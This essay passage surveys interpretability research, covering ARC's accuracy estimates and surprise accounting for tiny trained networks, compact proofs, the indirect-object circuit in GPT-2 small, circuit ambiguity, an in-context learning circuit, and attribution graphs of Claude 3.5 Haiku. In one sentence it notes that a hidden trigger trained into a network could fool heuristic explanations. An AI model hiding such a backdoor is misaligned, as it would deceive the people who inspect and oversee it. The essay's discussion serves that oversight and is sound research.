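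ARC counts 14 bits of surprise for the signs of the ten weights and the comparisons of a, b, c and d with 1. It adds 4 bits for which of u and v is larger in each of the other four wedges, and 22 for the two near-equalities, for a total of 40. The 4 bits look redundant, because which of u and v is larger already follows from the algebra above, but the total is only approximate. ARC thinks the total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation used in training, since training probably had to make u and v almost equal. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody measured how much optimisation training used.

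### What changed at 32 and 432 weights

The 32-weight network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC could still analyse it in much the same way, but checking every region separately was no longer good enough. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so for longer sequences the surprise of checking them all would far exceed the bits in the weights. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network to reduce the number of checks. It produced two estimates that required different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It also built an improved version by hand that is 99.99 per cent accurate. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the trained network, but is less sure than with the smaller one.

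The 432-weight network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. It has far too many regions to check, so ARC looked for features in the hidden state instead.

The sum of neurons 2 and 4 is the largest input so far, or zero if every input has been negative. At each step, neuron 2 takes the previous sum, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new input exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the inputs 3, 1 and 5, the pair holds (0, 3), then (3, 0), then (3, 2), which sum to 3, 3 and 5.

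Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest input. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the second-to-last input, and neuron 1 ignores the third-to-last. ARC calls these leave-one-out maxima. They are useful because leaving out an input lowers the maximum only if that input was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest input. For 3, 1 and 5, leaving out the 5 gives 3, while leaving out either of the others still gives 5. ARC used this idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99 per cent accurate.

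But the trained network has only 16 neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of them to neurons in the hand-built one. Its descriptions of five neurons relied on those neurons having few strong incoming connections, and most of the other 11 have many. These descriptions are also approximate, and ARC couldn't explain how the errors affect later neurons, where they matter more. Only 85 of the network's 432 weights feed the five neurons, so even if all 85 count as explained, about four fifths of the weights remain unexplained.

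ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. One reader soon found a formula that explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the input to four of the neurons, using the largest number so far, the second-largest and the time since the largest appeared. The formula didn't explain how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number. Another reader, Martin Keane, described the hidden state as following a spiral whose angle determines the chosen position. He also found that, after a large input, he could predict quite well which neurons would be active at each later step. Once the active neurons are known, every step is linear, so he could combine the steps into one matrix. This is progress, but nobody seems to have turned it into an estimate that matches sampling. In 2026 ARC announced a public contest for estimates of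 networks with random weights, because it considers trained networks challenging "even for tiny models".

### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

A stricter way to deduce accuracy from weights is to prove a minimum accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), before Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did so for permutations. Gross's team trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head, no neurons and about 8,300 weights, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

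Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a 50 gets roughly 40 times as much attention as a 47. The head then copies the number it attends to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

The longest proof runs a network on all 16.8 million possible sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention forms a weighted average. If the network is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence. The shorter proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, 4 million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95 per cent.

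Gross and colleagues also wrote 100 still shorter proofs, which treat some parts of the network as simpler than they are. For example, some describe the table that controls attention by a single pattern, "larger numbers get more". The best guaranteed about 70 per cent with 2²¹ operations, and others guaranteed around 30 per cent or almost nothing. These proofs tended to give better guarantees for networks whose attention the single pattern described more accurately. A guarantee is therefore a useful measure of a description's faithfulness, because a mistaken or vague description lowers it.

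A proof has to allow for the worst case in everything it doesn't explain. In the attention table, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, so describing the table by that pattern alone causes little error. But the table is a product of several smaller tables. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of those separately and allowed for the errors combining in the most harmful way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee was useless. By multiplying out the tables, they could see that the errors didn't combine this way, but they had no shorter argument.

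Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each of size 0.01. In the worst case they add up to 1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't build up in a network. If so, proofs will get worse with every layer, even when researchers understand the main mechanism.

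### Assuming that errors are random

ARC supported this work but concluded that provable guarantees are unrealistic for large networks. It prefers "heuristic explanations", which assume there is no further structure unless someone has pointed it out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that answer. Interpretability researchers already reason this way. When Olah and colleagues traced how early curve detectors activate later ones, they could reasonably assume that no "anti-curve" neuron cancelled the effect, whereas a proof would have had to rule out such a neuron.

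Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the networks that find the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the 95 per cent proof but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. According to ARC, its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than any of the short proofs' guarantees. But new evidence can overturn such an explanation. If someone had trained a hidden trigger into a network, treating the unexplained part as random would give a confident wrong answer until somebody found the trigger.

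The assumption works best when the weights are random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied random-weight networks made only of layers of neurons. They started from the known distribution of the inputs and calculated how each layer changes the distribution's average and spread. For more precision, they also tracked statistics called cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best methods had 10 to 100 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of computation. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

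Such a four-layer network has about 330,000 weights, but the 432-weight network is harder to estimate because training has arranged its weights in ways that nobody has fully described, and the random-weights assumption doesn't hold for them. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues suggest dividing a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this to future work.

### Does a good estimate show understanding?

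ARC's definition seems too weak in one respect. Accuracy is a single number, whereas Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding includes predicting what a network does on arbitrary inputs. Someone could estimate a random network's average output very well without being able to predict its output for any particular input. Similarly, the Clock and Pizza networks both do modular addition almost perfectly, so their accuracy doesn't show which method each one uses.

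ARC answers that it wants to estimate any quantity of interest, and accuracy is only the simplest example. We could also estimate how often the 432-weight network is right when the largest number comes last, or how often a Pizza network fails when only one circle is left. Enough such estimates would distinguish the methods. This is a good answer, but it sets a much more demanding standard than estimating the single number in ARC's challenge.

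I think ARC is right to call its account of the 432-weight network incomplete, because it couldn't describe 11 of the neurons and so couldn't produce an estimate. The definition can still seem too strong, since a person might know how a mechanism works without being able to calculate how often it fails, and the leave-one-out maxima are a real discovery even without an estimate. But requiring an estimate guards against explanations like "Donkey Kong transistor", which sound informative but wouldn't help anyone calculate how well the chip works.

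Surprise accounting is a less secure standard. Noticing the OR gate counts as 1 bit of surprise only because ARC assumed the gate had to be an AND or an OR. If it could have been any of the 16 two-input gates, noticing it would count as 4 bits. For a trained network, the choice of alternatives is much less obvious, and both the total surprise and the amount of optimisation depend on that choice.

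The account of the ten-weight network does about as well as any account could on the four measures of completeness. It covers every input and every weight, it predicts the error rate almost exactly, and 40 bits is far less than the 320 needed to store ten weights at the usual 32 bits each. It also connects the weights to the behaviour at every step, the network has only one behaviour to explain, and a person can check all of this in an afternoon.

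ARC doesn't require that last property. It hopes that programs will find explanations by adjusting many free parameters to minimise surprise, and it would accept a lookup table for memorised facts if no better explanation existed. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC recommended estimating the chance of rare failures to test whether interpretability methods are useful for safety. A reliable warning that a system might behave dangerously once in a billion inputs would be valuable even if nobody could follow the calculation. But a person who wanted to know why the system might fail, or whether another network has the same fault, would need an explanation they could read. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

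## The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Most interpretability researchers study language models far larger than ARC's networks, and they usually explain one behaviour at a time. The best-known of these explanations concerns GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has about 124 million weights and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the last clause, the person who receives the drink, and John is its subject.

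In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built sentences like this one from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. They measured the model's preference by the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

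A person could do this task by listing the names, crossing out any name that occurs twice, and choosing the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads of seven kinds carry out this procedure.

### From the second "John" to "Mary"

The researchers worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. For each head, they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced what that head sent directly to the output with what it sends for a sentence with three unrelated names. A large drop in the logit difference meant the head was helping to choose the right name. They then used the same method to find the heads that influence those heads.

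At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Previous token heads also copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went", and induction heads at the second "John" attend to "went". Induction heads were already known for continuing repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, they raise the score of "B". Here they help to provide a second signal that "John" is a repetition and where it first occurred.

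At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) collect this information from the second "John". They make the next heads attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its earlier position. To separate the two signals, the researchers built inputs that reversed one of them, and the position mattered more.

Three name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its score. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated from the weights what each would write if it attended only to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. The researchers speculate that this helps the model avoid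 large losses when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues did not expect the last kind of head, the backup name mover. When they removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads began copying the name instead. The circuit includes eight of these backup heads. The researchers suspect that dropout produced them, since a model that loses random parts during training learns not to depend on any single part.

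The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. The researchers tested this with passages that introduce John and Mary, add a sentence about Mary's day, and end with John giving some milk to a person the model has to name. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23 per cent of these passages, up from 0.7 per cent in the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes them.

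### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also proposed three tests for a circuit as a whole. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model M, and F(C) that of the circuit C alone. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average activation over sentences that follow the same template and contain three different names.

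The faithfulness test requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. It was 0.46, or 13 per cent of 3.56.

The completeness test requires the circuit and the model to behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where C∖K is the circuit without the heads in K. If the circuit omits a backup head, removing the heads it backs up will disable the circuit but not the model, and the difference will be large.

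The minimality test requires every head v in the circuit to matter under some condition. For each v there should be a set K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. A backup name mover can pass this test because it matters once the regular name movers are removed.

Every head made a difference of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold. The completeness scores were more worrying. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only some of them. Removing random subsets, or all the heads of one kind, gave small differences. But when they built subsets one head at a time to maximize the difference, it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads of several kinds, and the researchers left them unexplained.

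They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was more faithful than the full circuit, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the model's, but removing heads at random or by type easily showed that it was incomplete. Both circuits did about equally badly against the harder search.

All these tests left the model's neurons running. Removing any single layer of neurons except the first did little damage, but removing all the later layers of neurons together made the model unable to do the task. The neurons therefore do something essential that the circuit doesn't describe.

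### What the scores depend on

A circuit's score depends on what replaces the activations outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues found that setting them to zero gave erratic results, probably because later parts of the model rely on their usual average. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, since every sentence repeats one. They instead used averages over sentences with three different names, which remove the repetition but keep the information that a name comes next. The circuit therefore explains why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it predicts a name at all.

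In 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders argued that the usual measures of a circuit's quality are not robust. For example, a circuit that is faithful on average can score very badly on individual prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), Wu, Tonin and Cevher studied this problem and two others in automated methods, which score every connection in a model and keep the highest-scoring ones.

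They think the poor scores on individual prompts are mostly harmless. They measure faithfulness by dividing the change in the circuit's output by the change in the model's output when the input changes. If the model's output barely changes, even a small discrepancy moves the ratio far from the ideal value of 1. For example, a change of 0.01 in the model and 0.21 in the circuit gives a ratio of 21, although the changes differ by only 0.2.

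A more serious problem is that rewording a prompt can change the circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher took 1,000 prompts that posed the same task in different templates, and identified a circuit for each prompt separately. When GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Both GPT-2 small and a Pythia model also used different circuits for different templates of the indirect-object task. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, the researchers conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable.

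That conclusion is probably too strong. They compared individual connections, whereas Wang and colleagues listed whole heads, and two sets of connections could carry out the same three steps. A researcher could then still describe one algorithm for the task and the different ways the model runs it. But the result does mean that the list of 26 heads describes an average over 15 templates, and the model may use different connections for a new sentence.

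### When several circuits fit

A network with three parts can have more than one faithful circuit. Suppose the input x is 0 or 1, A and B each copy it, and the output is Y = A OR B, which is 1 if either is 1. If we keep A and set B to zero, the output still equals x. The same is true if we keep B and set A to zero, or keep both, so all three circuits are perfectly faithful.

Preferring the smallest circuit rules out only the circuit with both parts, which is the correct one. It can't decide between A alone and B alone, because swapping their names leaves the network unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws this conclusion from a similar minimal example. When a symmetry of the model swaps two minimal explanations, no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them.

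Interchange interventions, like those in the earlier addition example, break the tie by replacing the activation of only A or only B with its activation on the other input.

| Intervention | Network's output | Prediction if Y = A | Prediction if Y = B | Prediction if Y = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, change A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 0, change B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, change A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
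| x = 1, change B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the explanation with both parts is right every time. The circuit that contains only A would also fail the completeness test of Wang and colleagues. Removing A from that circuit leaves nothing, while removing A from the network leaves B, so the two outputs differ when x is 1. The circuit with both parts also passes their minimality test, because each part matters once the other is gone. This test suits networks with redundant parts better than asking for the smallest circuit does.

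Some redundant parts of a language model may act only in certain contexts, so nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations. Adding more types of intervention can rule out some of these explanations. *Dead Salmons* notes that dropping interventions can only leave more explanations that fit perfectly.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit one small network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, and 85 circuits had perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, which makes 45,543 explanations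 in total.

They also proposed an algorithm first and then searched for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers found both algorithms, in a total of 159 places, and every match passed every interchange intervention. Causal abstraction therefore didn't single out one explanation here either.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of circuits, but the effect levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

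These counts somewhat overstate the problem. A circuit counted as perfect if it got the right answers by itself, so A alone and B alone would both have qualified in the OR example. The network also performs one definite calculation, and much of the ambiguity comes from translating its continuous activations into gates. But an explanation in terms of names and duplicates is also a translation, so the result still gives researchers reason to keep looking after they find one circuit that works.

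### Stricter evidence

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation needn't be unique, and that perhaps any explanation will do if it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for many practical purposes, provided that someone tests the predictions on cases that weren't used to find the explanation. But it means giving up on finding out how the network works. For that purpose, they suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, and requiring evidence that every part it leaves out has no effect.

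Wu, Tonin and Cevher tried to make circuit discovery more reliable by proving that their method for scoring connections ranks them correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. Suppose an input x rises from 0 to 1. One branch computes y = x² and adds y² to the output, and the other adds 0.8x, so the first raises the output by 1 and the second by 0.8. The older method multiplies the total change in a branch's activation by the output's average sensitivity to that activation. This gives 0.67 for the first branch and 0.8 for the second, so it ranks them in the wrong order. The new method multiplies each small change in the activation by the sensitivity at that point and adds up the results, which gives the correct values of 1 and 0.8.

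In practice, the new method's circuits were at least as stable as the older method's when the researchers drew a new sample of prompts. However, the theorem guarantees only the ranking, not that the highest-scoring connections form a complete circuit. It also doesn't cover the OR example, because an OR isn't a sum of branches.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) think the weak point is the step from experimental results to claims about mechanisms. They want researchers to treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis to test, and to establish that a network uses the information they find in it. They also distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role. An ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it does. For example, removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only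 5 per cent, while the separate test of copying showed what they do.

After working out the roles, researchers still have to learn how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues take an example from a study of mice by Li and colleagues (2016). While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. Together, the results suggest that each side can maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone.

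This is good advice, and Wang and colleagues had already followed some of it by removing several heads at once. But Hu and colleagues offer principles without specifying how many interventions are enough. The difficulty is that 26 heads have 67 million subsets, most of which nobody has tested.

### A circuit that outperforms its model

Gao and Gao (2026) make the most ambitious recent claim of completeness in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. They label sentences in the prompt with arbitrary words, such as "bar" after a complaint about cold soup and "foo" after a description of a pleasant evening. After up to twelve examples, the model must label a new sentence. They studied three models with three to four billion weights each, mainly Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads.

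According to Gao and Gao, about twenty heads in the model's middle layers write the class of each sentence into the residual stream at the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads in later layers compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the labels that match. The readers work properly only when some label has already appeared twice. The model retrieves the right label about 20 per cent of the time with one example per class and 96 per cent of the time with six.

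About two dozen other heads, which the researchers call brakes, lower the score of the most recent label. Removing them nearly triples the model's preference for the right label but also makes the model favour whichever label came last. The brakes resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, and here they measurably reduce the bias towards the last label.

The researchers measured performance by the margin, which is the natural logarithm of the right label's probability minus the natural logarithm of the other label's probability. They kept their chosen heads and replaced the output of all the others at the last position of the prompt. With 79 heads, the circuit retained about 60 per cent of the model's margin. They then added 110 heads found by studying labels with meanings, such as "animal" and "food". With all 189 heads, the circuit outperformed the whole model. The margin rose from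 0.55 to about 1.44 when the labels were words like "foo" and "bar", and from 1.14 to about 2.40 when they were rarer invented words. Random sets of heads did worse than the model. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates.

The higher margin does show that the 189 heads are enough to retrieve the label at the last position. But Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness as closeness to the model, so an overshoot counts against a circuit as much as a shortfall does. The additional heads improved the circuit's performance on the task but made it less faithful. For "foo" and "bar", the circuit with 79 heads was off by about half of the model's margin, and the one with 189 heads by about 160 per cent.

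In the modular addition network, discarding everything outside the five frequencies also improved performance. Nanda and colleagues explained this by leftovers from memorisation that training was still removing. Gao and Gao attribute the improvement in their circuit to further brakes among the heads they discarded. If they are right, those heads have a function in the whole model, and a complete account of how strongly it prefers a label would have to include them.

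The match was much closer for labels with meanings. Qwen3-4B's margin averaged 5.40 when the labels "animal" and "food" were used correctly and 0.35 when they were exchanged. Half the sum of these margins, 2.87, is the part that follows the examples, and half their difference, 2.52, is the part that follows the meanings of the words. The 189 heads came within 0.16 of the first part when the replacement activations came from other prompts of the same kind, but overshot by 0.97 when the researchers used averages instead.

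The choice of replacement mattered even more in an earlier test by Gao and Gao. When they used averages from ordinary text, their named heads did no better than a random set or no heads at all, so a researcher who had tried only that version would have rejected the circuit. Gao and Gao also found that an error in matching the labels had shifted their first results by up to a full unit of margin.

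The claim of completeness is also narrow in other ways. The researchers replaced heads only at the last position, so the intact model still built the memory that the readers use, and they kept the neurons in the late layers. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they didn't remove subsets of the circuit to look for backups, and they say they haven't run the corresponding minimality test. Instead, they checked their groups of heads on new prompts. Removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads barely changed it.

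They do have a good explanation for why the circuit is so large. No head directly contributes more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. Many more take part, and amplifying three readers couldn't make up for the loss of the other seventeen.

### Combining circuits for different tasks

The indirect-object circuit explains very little of GPT-2 small. Each head has about 197,000 weights, so the circuit's 26 heads contain about 5 million, or 4 per cent of the model's total. Even for these weights, the explanation mostly describes what each head does as a whole. Wang and colleagues used the weights to check that the name movers copy names, but did not have time for a similar analysis of the induction heads.

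Tasks share parts of their circuits, which makes explaining the model one circuit at a time more feasible than if every task needed its own 26 heads. Wang and colleagues found induction heads serving a new function, and saw early evidence that heads that lower the right answer's score also appear in other tasks. Hu and colleagues cite 2024 studies by Merullo and colleagues and by Tigges and colleagues, which found that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same across tasks, stages of training and model sizes, even when different heads carry it out. Gao and Gao also found heads that detect repeated tokens in their models. These heads help to signal that the prompt contains labels worth copying.

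A general description such as "signals that this token occurred before, and where" might cover both uses, which would help integrate explanations of different behaviours. But two circuits that share a head may use it for different things. Wu, Tonin and Cevher examined transformers in which training had set most of the weights to zero, hoping that the models would use one circuit for every wording of a task. As the number of non-zero weights fell, circuits for different wordings overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had learned a common algorithm or were using the same parts for unrelated tasks.

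Shared heads also make the experiments harder to interpret. In two of the three models that Gao and Gao studied, removing the heads that detect repetition weakened the internal signal for repeated labels, as expected, but the effect on the answers didn't follow the pattern they had seen in Qwen3-4B. They think those heads also carry other information, which the ablation removed too.

A library of circuits would therefore need rules for what happens when several are active at once. In the prompts about animals and food, for instance, the examples and the meanings of the words influence the model's answer about equally. Gao and Gao's circuit accounts for the examples' influence, but most of the meanings' influence comes from outside it. When the labels are exchanged, the two influences nearly cancel, so someone who knew only the circuit would expect the model to choose the right label much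 more confidently than it does.

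## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

The parts of the indirect-object circuit are whole attention heads, and a head can do different jobs in different texts. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published two papers that use much finer parts and explain one output at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

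Each attribution graph shows which features influenced which others between the prompt and one chosen output token. The graph describes a surrogate model built to imitate Haiku, so every claim about Haiku itself needs a further test.

### A substitute for the neurons

Superposition makes single neurons poor units of analysis, so researchers try to recover the features that overlap in them, usually with a sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation x, computes a much longer list f = ReLU(Ex + b), and approximates x as Df. Training adjusts E, b and D to reduce the squared error of this approximation, with a penalty for having many active entries in f. The columns of D form a dictionary of directions, and a weighted sum of a few of them approximates each activation. A sparse autoencoder reads features as in the earlier example of five arrows in two dimensions, but learns the arrows and thresholds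 from data.

An autoencoder describes what a layer contains but not how the layer computes it. A transcoder receives the input of a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output, so it can take the layer's place. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer of neurons and all later ones. If x_k is the stream at layer k, the features there are

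a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k),

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The predicted output of the neurons in layer m is

ŷ_m = D_1m a_1 + D_2m a_2 + … + D_mm a_m.

The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active at each token.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well such a surrogate works alone on a smaller, 18-layer research model. When they replaced all its neurons with a transcoder of 10 million features, the most likely next token matched the original model's in about 50 per cent of cases. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens, would probably be higher. The 50 per cent figure doesn't apply to Haiku, whose transcoder reconstructs the neurons' outputs less accurately,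 with a normalised error of 21.7 per cent compared with 11.5 per cent for the smaller model.

A surrogate that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular output, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They run the original model, record the differences between the neurons' real outputs and the transcoder's predictions, and add them back as fixed quantities called error nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns (the shares A_ij) and the divisors in the model's rescaling steps at their values in the original model.

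The corrected surrogate gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, but this is no evidence that it works the same way. A surrogate whose transcoders always predicted zero would also match the model exactly after correction, because the error nodes would supply the neurons' entire output.

Freezing these quantities makes the direct effects of features on one another linear. A feature s with activation a_s contributes a_s w_st to the input of feature t, where the weight w_st is fixed for that prompt. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a feature for Texas, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature that promotes capitals, and −0.2 from an error node. Its input is exactly the sum of these contributions, 3. Each arrow in an attribution graph represents one such contribution.

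### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first inferring that Dallas is in Texas, or by using a learned direct association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph to find out which it does.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so they prune it. They take the absolute size of each input to a node and divide by the total. In the example with invented numbers, Texas gets 59 per cent, the capital feature 35 per cent and the error node 6 per cent. If A is the table of all these shares, then A² gives the influence along paths of two steps, A³ along paths of three, and so on. The total is

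B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The researchers keep the nodes with the most influence on the output and then the most important arrows between them. With the usual settings in *Circuit Tracing*, this removes about nine tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 of the arrows.

The remaining graph is still too complicated to read, so the researchers label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes". For the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use the two-step route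 and the shortcut at the same time.

The researchers then tested this account by inhibiting features in Haiku itself, and the results fit the graph. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active while the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something other than a capital.

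The most convincing test replaced the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues found features for California by making a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin couldn't produce that answer, so some part of the model must take a representation of a state and find its capital. Swaps also worked with places that aren't American states, although some required a stronger intervention.

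These experiments are less exact than the arrows suggest. The researchers usually have to push features to a negative multiple of their original activation, because setting them to zero often changes too little. In *Circuit Tracing* they freeze attention and intervene over the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Some predicted changes are also guaranteed. If feature A writes directly to feature B and everything between them is fixed, inhibiting A has to reduce B's input. The later effects are the informative ones, especially those on the model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the results, which makes the tests more credible.

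### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they say that even there they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is subjective, since they set no standard for "satisfying" beforehand. Reporting it was still unusually candid, and the low success rate is a reason not to treat the Dallas graph as typical.

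Two scores measure how much of a graph does not depend on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. In a graph of the 18-layer model completing "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the scores were 0.80 and 0.61. The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If every node gets 80 per cent of its input from features or tokens, only 64 per cent of the influence along a two-step path is explained.

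With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the figures for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. The cross-layer transcoder has a large advantage here because it shortens paths. In the graphs for another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones.

Pruning a graph leaves more unexplained. For an acronym prompt, the graph's completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55, and 0.58 with 27. The 27-node graph is much easier to follow, but more than two fifths is unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues didn't score the hand-drawn diagrams, because those diagrams omit necessary but dull features by design, such as features indicating that a prompt is about arithmetic.

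The scores describe the surrogate, and a feature in it could have a different effect in the original model. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how later features changed. The predicted and actual rankings of these effects had a correlation of 0.72. They also disturbed the surrogate and the original in the same way and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the two changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). After several layers, the changes differed greatly, particularly in size. The graphs are therefore reasonably good at showing which features affect which in nearby layers, but much worse at predicting how strongly a change will affect the distant output.

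### What the simplifications leave out

Frozen attention is the most limiting idealisation. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because an induction head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". Because attention is frozen, the attribution graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally". It doesn't show why the head attends to that word, which is what a reader would want explained.

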